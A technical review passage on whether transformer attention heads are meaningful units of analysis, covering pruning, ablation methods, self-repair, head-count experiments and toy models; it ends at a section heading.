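Pruning can show that a model's average score holds up without a head, but not that the head does nothing. In *Active-Dormant Attention Heads*, Guo, Pai and colleagues (2024) found that head 25 in layer 16 of Llama 2-7B is an attention sink on Wikipedia text, where zeroing it barely changes the loss. On computer code, the same head is active and zeroing it greatly increases the loss. Pruning based on Wikipedia alone would therefore remove a head that matters for code. *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (2024) mentions other heads that contribute only to non-English text or to particular topics.

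In *Identifying and Evaluating Inactive Heads in Pretrained LLMs*, Sandoval-Segura, Wang and colleagues (2025) chose which heads to switch off separately for each input. Across 14 models, they could zero more than 12% of heads on average while keeping accuracy on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam, within 1% of the original. Because the idle heads can differ between inputs, this result doesn't identify heads that could be permanently deleted.

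The general problem was already visible in image classifiers. In *What Do Compressed Deep Neural Networks Forget?*, Hooker, Courville and colleagues (2019) removed half of a network's individual weights, and average accuracy fell from 76.7% to 75.9%. But accuracy on 170 image classes shifted significantly relative to that average, and the losses were much more concentrated than the gains. The images most affected tended to be unusual or hard to classify.

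Chowdhury and Batista-Navarro (2026), in *Fewer Heads, Fewer Memories*, found something similar with attention heads. They froze the weights of GPT-2-XL and trained gates to find heads that the model didn't need for predicting Wikipedia text. Removing 729 of its 1,200 heads lowered its perplexity (a measure of how uncertain the model is about the next token) on such text from 10.08 to 9.16, while removing as many at random raised it to 147. The model was therefore better without the 729 heads by the usual standard, but the number of training passages it could recite word for word fell from 5,590 to 315.

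Losing exact recitation is good for privacy, but it shows how much a model can lose while its headline score improves. Exact recitation is a fragile ability, though. The test required 16 correct tokens in a row, and if errors were independent, a model that got each token right 84% of the time would pass about as rarely as the pruned one did. The choice of benchmark also changed which heads looked redundant. When Chowdhury and Batista-Navarro trained the gates on a different word-prediction test, they got a different set of heads to remove, 558 instead of 729.

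HydraHead has the same weakness when Tan and colleagues further reduce the number of heads that keep full attention. The table gives its scores after retraining as that number falls.

| Heads with full attention | Easy benchmarks | Hard reasoning | Finding one hidden fact | Harder retrieval with several keys |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 112 (25%) | 62.7 | 31.7 | 98.7 | 38.4 |
| 56 (12.5%) | 62.6 | 27.8 | 81.4 | 17.9 |
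| 45 (10%) | 62.7 | 26.0 | 89.1 | 18.7 |

Scores on the easy benchmarks, mostly common-sense questions, don't change, while the harder retrieval score halves. Even in the last row, enough heads remain to include all 29 that the researchers had called critical for retrieval, so the "replaceable" heads evidently still contribute something, at least in combination.

The behaviours that matter for safety are often much rarer than these. Suppose a model relies on one head to detect when a request for a dangerous chemical is disguised as something innocent, and one input in ten thousand is such a request. A benchmark of 10,000 typical questions would contain about one, so deleting the head would lower the score by 0.01 percentage points. Sandoval-Segura and colleagues' tolerance of 1% is about a hundred times as large. A set of 500 questions, the size that Nguyen and colleagues used, would contain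 no such request 95% of the time.

A learned gate would do no better. Chowdhury and Batista-Navarro trained theirs for 1,000 steps, with 8 passages per step. Even if their data had included the disguised requests at the same rate, training would have had a 45% chance of never drawing one. In that case, nothing would have kept that gate open.

The same loss is large in use, where failing on one request in ten thousand means 100,000 failures in a billion requests. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) warn in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* that a model can look safe in a small test and still reveal dangerous information at that scale. An engineer who already worries about disguised requests can expose the damage at once by writing a thousand of them and comparing the refusals before and after pruning, but this only works for behaviours somebody has thought to test.

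## What happens when a head is ablated

Pruning studies measure whether a model can do without a head, whereas researchers who ablate a head during a run usually want to know what it was doing there. The drop in performance is often a misleading measure of the head's contribution, partly because it depends on what they put in the head's place, and partly because the rest of the model can make up for some of the loss.

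### Three ways to remove a head

Zero ablation measures how well the model performs when a head writes nothing. However, the head may write nearly the same vector on every text, and later layers may rely on that vector. Li and Subramani note that there is no reason to expect zero to be a neutral value for a component.

Mean ablation keeps this constant part and removes only what varies between texts, so it shows how much the model depends on what the head picked up from the particular input. The result depends on which texts are averaged. Wang and colleagues, who found zero ablation noisy, averaged over their three-name sentences. Averaging over the Mary-and-John sentences would have kept the information that one name appears twice, because every one of them repeats a name.

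Resample ablation replaces the head's output with its output on a different text, usually chosen at random. The replacement is an output the head actually produces, whereas an average of its outputs may match none of them. But the replacement carries information about the wrong text, so the experiment measures the effect of adding false information as well as the effect of removing the original information.

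Li and Janson (2024), in *Optimal ablation for interpretability*, call these two kinds of damage deletion and spoofing. To keep spoofing to a minimum, they search for the constant output that harms the model's predictions least. They tried this on the task of choosing between two names. For the median head or MLP layer, the loss was only 11% of the loss under zero ablation, 18% of that under resample ablation and 33% of that under mean ablation. Most of what looked like importance therefore came from the replacement value. (Their method has a blind spot of its own, since a constant can supply anything that is the same for every sentence in the task.)

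### Direct effect and self-repair

Part of a head's output reaches the final scores without passing through any later component. The head's direct effect is the amount this part adds to the score, or logit, of the correct next token. One would expect removing the head to cost at least that much, because later components lose an input too. Often it costs less. Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, define the difference as

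$$\text{self-repair} = \Delta\text{logit} - \Delta\text{DE},$$

where $\Delta\text{logit}$ is the change in the correct token's score and $\Delta\text{DE}$ is the change in the head's direct effect. Suppose a head has a direct effect of 0.5, and an ablation brings that to zero, but the score falls by only 0.2. Self-repair is then −0.2 − (−0.5) = 0.3. Changes elsewhere in the model made up for 0.3 of the lost 0.5.

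To check that they had found every name mover in GPT-2 Small, Wang and colleagues ablated the three they knew of at once. They expected the circuit to fail, but the logit difference fell by only 5%. When they repeated their search in the damaged model, they found other heads now writing the right name, and labelled the eight strongest "backup name movers". In the intact model, four of the eight had already behaved much like name movers, while the others copied both names or favoured the wrong one. Wang and colleagues suspected that the backups came from dropout, which randomly switches off parts of a network during training and so favours redundancy.

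McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023), in *The Hydra Effect*, showed that a model trained without dropout can still compensate for ablation. They studied a 7-billion-parameter model from DeepMind's Chinchilla family on 1,209 factual prompts, such as one asking which sport Honus Wagner played. They resample-ablated one whole attention layer at a time and recorded the direct effect of every layer before and after. In their examples, a later attention layer raised its contribution, which they likened to the Hydra growing new heads. Late MLP layers, which lowered the score of the top answer in the intact model, lowered it less after the ablation. In the middle layers, the two changes together made up for about 70% of the lost effect.

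McGrath and colleagues also described two toy mechanisms that would make an ablation look harmless. In erasure, a later component always subtracts whatever an earlier component wrote, so the pair contributes nothing. In self-repair, the later component supplies the earlier one's contribution only when it is missing. Removing the earlier component leaves the output unchanged in both cases, so a single ablation can't distinguish them.

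The Hydra experiments removed whole layers on one kind of prompt. Rushing and Nanda ablated single heads on ordinary text, including a million tokens of Pythia-1B's training data. For each head, they examined the 2% of tokens where its direct effect was largest. Self-repair occurred for many heads in later layers, across several model families, but it was rarely complete and varied enormously from token to token. Sometimes the score rose when they removed a head whose direct effect had been to raise it.

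Some of the repair came from LayerNorm, which divides the residual stream by a measure of its size before the model computes its final scores. Removing a head whose output points the same way as the rest of the stream shrinks the stream, so the division boosts everything left in it. Rushing and Nanda estimate that this offsets about 30% of a head's direct effect on average, though they call the figure a rough guide. Zero ablation disturbs the size most. For one head in Pythia-160M, it shrank the stream on all the selected tokens, while resample ablation did so on 91% of them.

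Rushing and Nanda traced another part of self-repair to individual MLP neurons that erase some of a head's output. If a head adds $x$ to a score and a neuron that reads the head subtracts $0.7x$, the net gain is $0.3x$. When the head is removed, the neuron no longer subtracts, so the score falls by only $0.3x$. A few such neurons did much of the repair on any one token, but different prompts involved different neurons. They concluded that self-repair probably has no single explanation.

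An attention head can do the same thing as these neurons. *Copy Suppression* (McDougall, Conmy and colleagues, 2023) found that head 7 in layer 10 of GPT-2 Small, one of the negative name movers, lowers the score of a word that the model is about to copy from earlier in the text. When an ablation reduces this copying, the head suppresses less, which accounted for 39% of self-repair in one setting.

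### Ablation as a dose

Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026) argue in *Every Ablation Is a Dose* that self-repair has a single explanation. In their account, later units always respond to a component with a fixed strength, and ablating the component reveals this response rather than switching on a new one. A single ablation gives only one damaged state to compare with the intact one, so they varied the damage in steps.

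They asked four models with 7 to 9 billion parameters whether statements were true or false. Every true statement had a false partner that differed in one detail. In each model they found a "core" of one or two MLP neurons, and giving the core its value from the partner statement removed more than half of the model's preference for the right verdict. Let $a(x)$ be a core neuron's activation on a statement and $a(x')$ its activation on the partner. Their midpoint is $m = \frac{1}{2}(a(x) + a(x'))$ and their contrast is $\Delta = a(x') - a(x)$. To give the neuron a dose $\lambda$, the researchers set its activation to

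$$a(\lambda) = m - \frac{\lambda}{2}\Delta.$$

Conversely, any replacement value $v$ corresponds to the dose

$$\lambda(v) = \frac{2(m - v)}{\Delta}.$$

Suppose the neuron's activation is 3 on a true statement and 1 on its false partner. Then $m = 2$ and $\Delta = -2$.

| Replacement value | Dose | What the neuron now signals |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | +1 | "True", as in the intact model |
| 2 | 0 | Neither verdict |
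| 1 | −1 | "False", as on the partner statement |
| 0 | −2 | "False", more strongly than the partner does |

Setting this neuron to zero reverses its signal instead of removing it, and pushes the activation past its value in the opposite case. Mean ablation works well here if the average over all statements is 2. But for a pair with activations of 2.6 and 2.4, the contrast is only −0.2, and the same average of 2 gives a dose of −5. Ahmad and colleagues found doses as large as 5.1 in magnitude under mean ablation. Resample ablation has roughly even odds of changing little or reversing the signal, depending on whether the replacement output comes from another true statement or a false one.

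The researchers then measured what each later unit $r$ contributes at each dose. Its contribution $E_r$ is the amount by which the model's preference for the right verdict falls when that unit alone takes the value it would have on the partner statement. They propose that this follows a straight line:

$$E_r(\lambda) = \text{own}_r + \gamma_r \lambda.$$

Here $\text{own}_r$ is what the unit contributes when the core signals neither verdict, and the slope $\gamma_r$ is how strongly the unit responds to the core. A unit with a positive slope is called a relay because it passes the core's signal on, and a unit with a negative slope is called a counterweight.

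One neuron in layer 38 of Gemma-2-9B has a slope of −0.73 and, for true statements, an own contribution of −0.33. In the intact model it therefore contributes −1.06, which works against the right verdict. It contributes −0.33 when the core's signal is removed and +0.40 when the signal is reversed. The neuron opposes the core throughout, and it supports the right verdict after the reversal only because the core now points to the wrong one. Someone who saw only the −1.06 and the +0.40 might mistake the neuron for a backup that compensates for the core.

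Of the 81 units that the core could influence, 68 fitted the law, 52 as counterweights and 16 as relays. Ahmad and colleagues fitted each line to doses of +1, 0 and −1, then tested it at +½ and −½, where its predictions were typically off by 9% of the unit's range. This is good evidence that the units respond gradually rather than switching suddenly, but weaker evidence that the response is a straight line. A unit mainly needed a slope reliably different from zero to count as fitting, and joining up neighbouring measurements predicted the half doses better than the line did. Responses also level off beyond −1, so the line can't reliably predict the effect of the zero ablation above, which has a dose of −2 under the formula.

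The researchers also tested whole attention heads, using the name circuit in GPT-2 Small. They used two of the name movers as the core, and ten of the circuit's heads come late enough to respond to them. Seven of the ten fitted the law, all with negative slopes. The copy-suppression head had by far the steepest slope, at −0.89, and the next steepest was −0.13. Of the remaining three heads, two barely responded. The third had a curved response, which became straight once the researchers also controlled the copy-suppression head, through which it received most of the signal.

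Five of the seven are backup name movers, and Ahmad and colleagues conclude from this that the backup behaviour was a release of opposition. The negative slopes don't establish that. A negative slope means only that a head helps more, or hinders less, as the name movers' signal weakens, which would also be true of a real backup. For example, a head that contributed 0.3 − 0.3$\lambda$ would fit the law perfectly, but it would be a real backup, contributing nothing in the intact model and 0.3 once the signal was gone.

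### Stepping in or letting go

Removing both the head and the later component can show whether the later one compensates by adding a contribution or by no longer subtracting one. For example, the head with a direct effect of 0.5 causes a drop of only 0.2 when removed. If the later component supplies the missing 0.3, removing it as well should increase the drop to 0.5. If it had been subtracting 0.3 and now subtracts nothing, removing it as well should leave the drop at 0.2.

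On this test, the backup name movers appear to compensate for the loss of the name movers. Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional Co-Ablation*, found that removing the three name movers reduced a logit difference of 2.57 by 0.28. Removing them together with the eight backups did 1.9 times as much damage as the sum of the individual removals. The researchers also scored every head by how much more its removal mattered once the name movers were gone. A known backup outranked a randomly chosen other head 94% of the time, compared with 67% for the best method that examined only the intact model. The figure dropped to about 40% when they first removed three other heads whose loss did similar damage, so the backups respond to the loss of the name movers specifically and not to damage in general.

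In *When Bigger Becomes Brittle*, Gupta, Kukreja and colleagues (2026) give the strongest evidence that both things happen. Using the same task, they removed heads that retrieve the right name and divided the repair into three parts: reduced suppression by copy-suppression heads, the net response of all other heads and MLP layers, and the effect of the final normalization. In GPT-2 XL, removing ten heads caused 0.97 logits of repair, of which 0.32 came from reduced suppression and 0.51 from the other heads and MLP layers. Reduced suppression could not have contributed much more, because the copy-suppression heads were subtracting only 0.41 logits before the ablation.

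Gupta and colleagues then did similar amounts of damage to Pythia models of different sizes.

| Model | Contribution removed | Less suppression | Other components | Normalization | Final loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 410M | 0.80 | 0.58 | 0.16 | 0.12 | −0.07 |
| 1B | 0.80 | −0.05 | 1.02 | 0.05 | −0.23 |
| 12B | 0.85 | 0.08 | 0.14 | 0.05 | 0.58 |

*All figures are in logits. A negative final loss means that the model did slightly better after the damage.*

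The smallest model recovers mostly through reduced suppression and the 1B model almost entirely through other components, although both are Pythia models trained on the same data in the same order. The "other components" column probably overstates how much other components compensate, because it includes any MLP neurons that merely stop erasing.

The two processes also interact. In the 1B model, one head supplied nearly all of the helpful response from other heads. When Gupta and colleagues held that head at its normal output, the final loss only rose from −0.23 to −0.13. When they also held the two copy-suppression heads at their normal outputs, the loss rose to 0.82. The most likely explanation is that the suppression heads keep suppressing when the backup head restores the signal they act on, and suppress less when it doesn't.

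So the release account is right about copy suppression and about many MLP neurons, but it isn't the whole story. It does correct the idea of spare parts waiting for an accident. Rushing and Nanda found that on more varied text, the "backup" heads sometimes move names while the name movers are intact. Retraining can make the change permanent. Chhabra, Zhu and Khalili (2025), in *Neuroplasticity and Corruption in Model Mechanisms*, trained GPT-2 Small further on the name task, and some of its backups became ordinary name movers. One raised its contribution from 0.4 to 1.8. That involved new weights, whereas self-repair happens within a single run, with the weights unchanged. (Compensation after a brain lesion can involve lasting change too.)

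### Which head is responsible?

McGrath and colleagues asked whether responsibility for an output belongs to the component that produces it in the intact model or to the components that would compensate if that one were removed. If a spare supplies the missing 0.3 in the earlier example, the head was responsible for 0.5 of the score, and the ablation understates its role. An engineer who wants to disable the behaviour has to find the spare too. If a counterweight was already subtracting 0.3, the output gained only 0.2 from the pair, so the ablation correctly measures how much the output depended on the head, and the direct effect overstates it. Removing the counterweight alone would make the behaviour stronger, which matters to anyone who ablates heads to change a model's refusals.

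In practice, self-repair may not ruin a list of important heads. Rushing and Nanda point out that a few heads usually matter far more than the rest, so underestimating their importance by half still leaves them at the top. Self-repair is a bigger problem for borderline heads and backup heads. Gong and colleagues prove that a fully dormant backup can look exactly like an irrelevant head to any method that examines heads one at a time in the intact model.

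In activation patching, the ranking of heads can also depend on whether a researcher copies a head's output from an altered prompt into a normal run or the other way round. *The Curse of Multiple Mediators* (Vaidyanathan, Arbour and colleagues, 2026) shows that the scores from the two directions differ by an interaction term, which reflects how much the head's effect depends on the state of the rest of the model. For the name task in GPT-2 Medium, the two rankings correlated at only 0.15. Effects also aren't additive across heads. In GPT-2 Small, ablating the 26 heads of the name circuit lowered the logit difference by about 4.7, but ablating all 144 heads lowered it by only 3.68.

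All this counts against the head on the third test for a unit, which is that changing it has a predictable, contained effect. Using the dose law, an engineer who knew the relevant slopes could predict much of the response to a small change. But most of the units that fit the law are not whole heads. Of the 68, 49 are single MLP neurons, one is a direction within an MLP layer, and 18 are single channels or directions inside attention heads. For whole heads, the evidence so far is that seven out of ten tested fit the law, in one small model from 2019.

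## Training models with different numbers and sizes of heads

Case studies, pruning and ablation all start from a trained model. Researchers can also train models with different numbers of heads and compare how functions are distributed across the heads. If functions merge, split or spread out when the number of heads changes, then some of what a case study finds inside a head is a result of how many heads the designers chose.

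### The usual rule

Designers rarely choose the number of heads and their size separately. They almost always set

$$\text{head size} = \frac{\text{model width}}{\text{number of heads}},$$

where the width is the length of each token's vector in the residual stream. A model of width 768 could have 12 heads of size 64 or 6 heads of size 128, and its attention layers would have the same number of weights either way. Amsel, Yehudai and Bruna (2024), in *On the Benefits of Rank in Attention Layers*, found that nearly every transformer follows this rule and that the few exceptions are within a factor of two. Popular software libraries even hard-code it. The three researchers know of no theoretical or experimental reason to prefer it.

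Average performance depends only mildly on how a model's width is split into heads. In an experiment from *SAS* (2025), a model of width 768 had a perplexity of 6.08 with one head and reached its best, 5.82, with 12. Perplexity then rose gradually as the number of heads increased to 96. In the small models of *Choosing the Number of Attention Heads from Intrinsic Dimension* (2026), a head count chosen before training matched one more than three times as large on two tasks, and did slightly better than pruning to the same count. Voita and colleagues had found that pruning did better, so it isn't clear that spare heads always help during training.

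### When heads are too small

Under the usual rule, a model with more heads has smaller heads. *Low-Rank Bottleneck in Multi-head Attention Models* (Bhojanapalli, Yun and colleagues, 2020) proves that this limits the attention patterns each head can produce. In a text of $n$ tokens, a head's scores fill an $n \times n$ table, but the head computes them from queries and keys with only $d_k$ entries each. The rank of the table (its number of linearly independent rows) therefore cannot exceed $d_k$, which is the bottleneck in the title. If $d_k$ is at least $n$ and the token vectors are linearly independent, a head can produce any attention pattern whose entries are all positive, given the right weights. If $d_k$ is smaller than $n$, no choice of weights works for some texts and patterns.

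The simplest example has a head of size 1 and two tokens, whose vectors are the single numbers 1 and 0. The second token's query is 0 whatever the weights are, so both of its scores are 0. It therefore always splits its attention equally and can't give one token 0.75 and the other 0.25.

BERT-Large has a width of 1,024 and was trained mostly on sequences of 128 tokens. The heads split the width between them, so with more than eight heads, each is smaller than 128 and can't represent every attention pattern. Bhojanapalli and colleagues trained the model with 8, 16 and 32 heads, keeping it at 336 million parameters. Its accuracy at judging whether one sentence follows from another was 85.0%, 84.5% and 84.4% respectively, which is a drop in the predicted direction but of only 0.6 points. When they fixed the head size at 128 in a model of width 512, going from 8 heads to 32 raised accuracy from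 83.5% to 84.9%. The extra heads also nearly doubled the number of parameters, so the gain can't be attributed to head size alone.

The theorem considers one text at a time and describes a worst case, since a useful head doesn't need to produce every possible pattern. Likhosherstov, Choromanski and Weller (2021), in *On the Expressive Power of Self-Attention Matrices*, showed that if each token attends to only a few others, the head size needed grows only logarithmically with the text's length. Real attention is usually sparse in this way, so the bottleneck is probably much less restrictive in practice than the figure of eight heads suggests.

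For some tasks, though, small heads are a serious handicap. Amsel and colleagues studied the task of picking, from a set of vectors, the one closest to a given vector. A single head as wide as the model can do this to any desired accuracy, because the dot product of two full vectors of equal length measures how close they are. A narrower head compares only projections of the vectors, and in a single layer, the number of such heads needed grows exponentially with the model's width. A second layer helps when the text is short. A job that fits in one wide head may therefore need many narrow ones, so whether heads pass the second test for a unit, that one job sits in one head, may depend on the head width the designers chose.

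### Why splitting helps anyway

The usual explanation for having several heads is that a token may need to attend to several things at once. *A Capacity-Based Rationale for Multi-Head Attention* (Micah Adler, 2025) gives a different explanation, which applies even when every token has exactly one correct target.

Suppose a layer has to store links between $m$ items, each pointing to one other item, in a model of width $d$. If $m$ is larger than $d$, the items' vectors must overlap, so each one partly resembles many others. Adler analyses a design in which each head handles the links to $B$ of the items. The score for a correct match grows in proportion to the head size $d_k$, while the noise from overlapping vectors is roughly

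$$\frac{B}{d}\sqrt{d_k \log m}.$$

To keep the noise below a fixed fraction of the correct score, the head needs

$$d_k \ge c\left(\frac{B}{d}\right)^2 \log m,$$

where $c$ is a constant. Take 512 items and a width of 64. One head that handles all the links has $B/d = 8$, so its size must be at least 64 times $c \log m$. Eight heads that each handle 64 links have $B/d = 1$, so they need only $c \log m$ each, or 8 times that amount in total. Splitting the work cuts the key budget to an eighth because each head has fewer wrong matches to confuse with the right one.

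The benefit stops once the heads are too small. To pick one token out of $\ell$ with high confidence, the size of a softmax head in this design must grow with $(\log \ell)^2$, however few links the head handles. Adler's lower limit for one head also applies only to this type of design, and a single head with a better design might do better.

Experiments suggest that trained models also benefit from having several heads. Adler trained a one-layer transformer to look up a word's stored partner and then find the word paired with that partner in the prompt, a task that never requires attending to more than one place. Models with several heads and a total key size of 512 reached near-perfect accuracy. Single-head models with a total key size of 256 or more either failed completely or levelled off at about 81%. But when the total key size was 64, eight heads of size 8 did worse than fewer, larger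 heads.

This account explains why heads are useful but gives little reason to expect each one to have a recognisable job. Adler's design splits links between heads because each head can hold only so many, and the split is arbitrary. One head might store both "France" to "Paris" and "needle" to "thread". Each head would be useful and separate, but a researcher would find no common theme in its links.

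### Do heads specialise more when there are more of them?

Kerce and Fox (2026), in *The Dual-Stream Transformer*, trained small language models with different numbers of heads and a nominal width of 512. They measured specialization by averaging each head's attention pattern over many texts and comparing the averages for every pair of heads. The score is the average of 1 minus the cosine similarity, so it is 0 if all the heads attend to the same places and 1 if their patterns don't overlap. They also measured entropy, which is lower when a head concentrates its attention on fewer tokens.

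| Heads | Specialization | Entropy | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.42 | 3.2 | 2.86 |
| 6 | 0.51 | 2.9 | 2.84 |
| 8 | 0.64 | 2.6 | 2.82 |
| 12 | 0.78 | 2.3 | 2.81 |
| 16 | 0.85 | 2.1 | 2.80 |

Specialization doubled while the loss fell by only 2%. The heads attended to more distinct places, but their functions weren't necessarily more distinct. Two heads can attend to the same word and copy different information from it, and this measure would count them as not specialized. Sharper attention may also explain part of the rise, because narrow patterns tend to overlap less than broad ones.

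The architecture is also unusual in that it splits the residual stream into a sum of two parts, with attention writing to one and MLP layers to the other. In these runs, heads could exchange information within the attention layer only through a small grid of weights, with one weight for each pair of heads. Going from 4 heads to 16 enlarges each grid from 16 weights to 256, so the models differed in more than head count. There are also problems with the numbers. A width of 512 doesn't divide evenly into 6 or 12 heads, and elsewhere Kerce and Fox give a loss of 2.48 for what seems to be the same six-head setup. The difference between that loss and the one in the table is unexplained, and it is six times the table's whole range of losses. The models were also small, at about 29 million parameters, and trained only on school materials.

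In the same work, when Kerce and Fox completely isolated the heads from each other, one head attended most strongly to the correct antecedent of a pronoun or description in 48% of cases. In the version with ordinary mixing, several heads each did so in 25% to 30% of cases. The way designers connect heads can apparently affect whether a task is concentrated in one head.

### A role that survived a change in head size

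Tokui, Yamaguchi and Kobayashi (2026) ran a better-controlled comparison in *Head Dimension Matters in Language Models for Long-Context Retrieval*. They trained 0.6-billion-parameter models that differed only in how their full-attention layers divided a fixed budget into heads, then counted retrieval heads, which find and copy a fact from earlier in a long text. The table gives averages over three training runs.

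| Head size | Heads in full-attention layers | Retrieval heads | Loss | Retrieval score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 128 | 96 | 7.0 | 1.911 | 31.3 |
| 256 | 48 | 8.3 | 1.888 | 35.5 |
| 512 | 24 | 6.3 | 1.912 | 41.2 |

*The retrieval score is out of 100, for texts of about 4,000 to 262,000 tokens.*

The loss and the number of retrieval heads barely changed. If retrieval needed a fixed number of weights regardless of how they were divided into heads, seven heads of size 128 should have become about two of size 512. But the models still had six or seven retrieval heads, which together contained several times as many weights. Training seems to have allocated a roughly fixed number of heads to retrieval rather than a fixed number of weights, which is some of the best evidence here that the boundaries between heads matter in the finished model.

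This evidence is only moderately strong. A head needed a score of just 0.1 to count as a retrieval head, and a wide head that meets this threshold could also have other functions. Retrieval scores also varied a lot between runs of the small models, although the widest heads again did best in a single set of runs at 3 billion parameters.

Changing the heads also affected the rest of the model. When Tokui and colleagues froze the attention matrices during the last stage of training, on long texts, the model with the widest heads still gained 7.35 points on retrieval, while the model with the narrowest heads gained nothing. The gain must have come from other parts of the model, such as the MLP layers and the token vectors, adapting to the heads. So a role may work differently in the two models even if it appears in a similar number of heads in each.

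### What theory predicts about specialization

Whether each head learns one thing may depend as much on the softmax as on the number of heads. *Specialization of softmax attention heads* (Sagitova, Duranthon and Zdeborová, 2026) analyses a single layer that has to pick out one relevant token from noise. Several hidden features of varying strength mark that token. At first all the heads learn the average signal together. Later they separate and learn the remaining features from strongest to weakest.

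With three features and eight heads, however, the heads learned the eight possible combinations of plus and minus signs, so every head responded to all three features rather than just one. When the researchers normalized attention across all the heads together instead of giving each head its own softmax, each head tended to learn a single feature. On images of handwritten digits, ordinary softmax heads likewise mixed several digits, while the jointly normalized heads learned distinct ones.

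A separate softmax is one of the main reasons for treating a head as a module, but in this model it produces mixed heads. So parts of a model that compute independently don't necessarily learn separate jobs. This model has only one layer and no output matrices, though, so language models may behave differently.

Hsu and Xu (2026), in *Attention-based representations for multi-task computation*, studied how many heads a set of tasks requires. With two small heads, linear classifiers can read off both the smallest and the largest number in a list, whereas a single head needs exponentially larger value vectors or finer numerical precision. One head followed by a linear classifier also can't tell whether two bits differ, but two heads can, with one detecting whether both bits are 1 and the other whether at least one is.

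The proof only counts heads and doesn't show that each head handles one task. Two heads could each carry a mixture of both answers, and a later layer could separate them. The number of heads required also depends on what comes after attention. For the version with $n$ bits, Hsu and Xu proved that the number of heads times the degree of the polynomial applied to their output must be at least $n$. A more complex readout can therefore make up for having fewer heads, and in a real transformer the MLP layers are far more complex than a linear classifier.

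### Grouped-query attention

It is hard even to count the heads in models such as Llama-3.1-8B, where groups of four heads share one set of keys and values. This arrangement, called grouped-query attention, saves memory, because a model that is writing text has to store the keys and values of all earlier tokens. Head $i$ in group $g$ computes

$$A_i X W_V^g W_O^i, \qquad A_i = \text{softmax}\left(\frac{X W_Q^i (X W_K^g)^\top}{\sqrt{d_k}}\right).$$

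Each head has its own query and output matrices, marked $i$, but shares its key and value matrices, marked $g$, with the rest of its group. The four heads in a Llama group can attend to different tokens and write to different parts of the residual stream. But if they attend to the same token, they all receive the same value vector.

The right unit then depends on the intervention. Deleting one head's output doesn't affect the other three, whereas editing the shared value matrix changes what all four copy. An accurate description of the group has to include both the heads' different attention patterns and the key and value matrices they share. Tokui and colleagues' 0.6-billion-parameter model with the widest heads had only one set of keys and values per full-attention layer, so all the heads in each of those layers formed a single group.

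An older design, *Talking-Heads Attention* (2020), blurs the boundary between heads even more by mixing their scores and attention weights. It sets the numbers of query-key heads, softmax patterns and value heads separately. One of its models had 6, 24 and 6 of these, so it had no single correct head count, and it predicted text better than a model with 6 of each.

### Does a role belong to the head or to the design?

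If heads' roles change with the number of heads, those roles depend partly on the architecture. Suppose a model with 16 heads per layer has one that only resolves pronouns, while in a version with 8, one head has to both resolve pronouns and match brackets. The dedicated pronoun head would be a feature of the first design rather than something every language model needs. Its role would still be real in that model, because deleting it would impair pronoun resolution but not bracket matching.

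Neither comparison between trained language models shows a job splitting or merging as the number of heads changes. Kerce and Fox measured how much attention patterns overlap, and Tokui and colleagues counted heads that pass a retrieval test. A direct test would track one specific job across models with different head counts and use ablation to see whether it splits or merges.

Defenders of head-level work can also reply that the boundaries engineers set between heads still shape what each head learns, because each has a limited size and, usually, its own softmax. The steady number of retrieval heads and the stronger pronoun head in the isolated design both support this reply. Engineers choosing the number of heads is not enough reason to dismiss them as units.

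But dividing attention into heads doesn't always give each head one recognisable job. It also produces Adler's arbitrary blocks of links and the mixed features found by Sagitova and colleagues. Engineers therefore need to check what the heads do in each new design. A list of heads to monitor in one model may be useless for its successor if the head size or grouping has changed, even if both models learned from the same data.

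## Toy models in which the true computation is known

Nobody knows the true computation in ordinary language models, so researchers also train very small models on data generated from a rule they chose. They can then see how training divided the computation among the heads.

### Why the output does not fix who does what

Some of the answer is plain algebra. Suppose two heads in a layer have the same attention pattern $A$, and write $M_1$ and $M_2$ for their OV circuits. Their combined output is

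$$A X M_1 + A X M_2 = A X (M_1 + M_2),$$

which depends only on the sum of the two OV circuits. Adding any matrix $D$ to $M_1$ and subtracting it from $M_2$ changes nothing later in the model. (A small head limits the rank of its OV circuit, which rules out some choices of $D$ but still leaves infinitely many.)

Suppose the layer's task is to copy two features of a token unchanged, so that the OV circuits must add up to the identity matrix. Here are three ways to do it:

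$$\begin{pmatrix}1&0\\0&1\end{pmatrix}
=\begin{pmatrix}1&0\\0&0\end{pmatrix}+\begin{pmatrix}0&0\\0&1\end{pmatrix}
=\begin{pmatrix}0.5&0\\0&0.5\end{pmatrix}+\begin{pmatrix}0.5&0\\0&0.5\end{pmatrix}
=\begin{pmatrix}0.5&0.5\\0.5&0.5\end{pmatrix}+\begin{pmatrix}0.5&-0.5\\-0.5&0.5\end{pmatrix}$$

If both heads attend to a token with the vector (3, 1), they write the following.

| Split | Head 1 writes | Head 2 writes | Total | Left without head 1 |
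|---|---|---|---|---|
| One feature each | (3, 0) | (0, 1) | (3, 1) | (0, 1) |
| Half of everything each | (1.5, 0.5) | (1.5, 0.5) | (3, 1) | (1.5, 0.5) |
| Mixtures | (2, 2) | (1, −1) | (3, 1) | (1, −1) |

With all heads intact, the three layers behave identically. Ablating head 1 removes one feature and leaves the other intact in the first layer, halves both features in the second, and shrinks the first feature and reverses the second in the third. Only the first layer's split passes the tests for a unit, and nothing in the model's predictions favours it. Weight decay, a common penalty on the squared size of the weights, doesn't favour it either, because the squared weights in the smallest value and output matrices that produce each split add up to 4.

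If the heads have different patterns $A_1$ and $A_2$, moving $D$ from one OV circuit to the other changes the output by $(A_1 - A_2) X D$. Suppose head 1 attends only to a token with the vector (3, 1) and head 2 only to one with (1, 1). The vectors differ by (2, 0), so any $D$ with a nonzero top row changes the output. The bottom row can still take any value, because the tokens have the same second feature. Over many texts, the differences will usually span every direction, and then only $D = 0$ leaves every output unchanged.

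Different patterns therefore fix each head's OV circuit, but only once the patterns themselves are given. Another pair of heads could use the blended patterns $B_1 = 0.75A_1 + 0.25A_2$ and $B_2 = 0.25A_1 + 0.75A_2$ and compute the same thing:

$$A_1 X M_1 + A_2 X M_2 = B_1 X (1.5M_1 - 0.5M_2) + B_2 X (1.5M_2 - 0.5M_1).$$

A real head may be unable to produce such a blend on every text, since its attention pattern is computed from its own queries and keys through a softmax. This limits the possible blends but doesn't guarantee that each head does only one job.

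### More rules than heads

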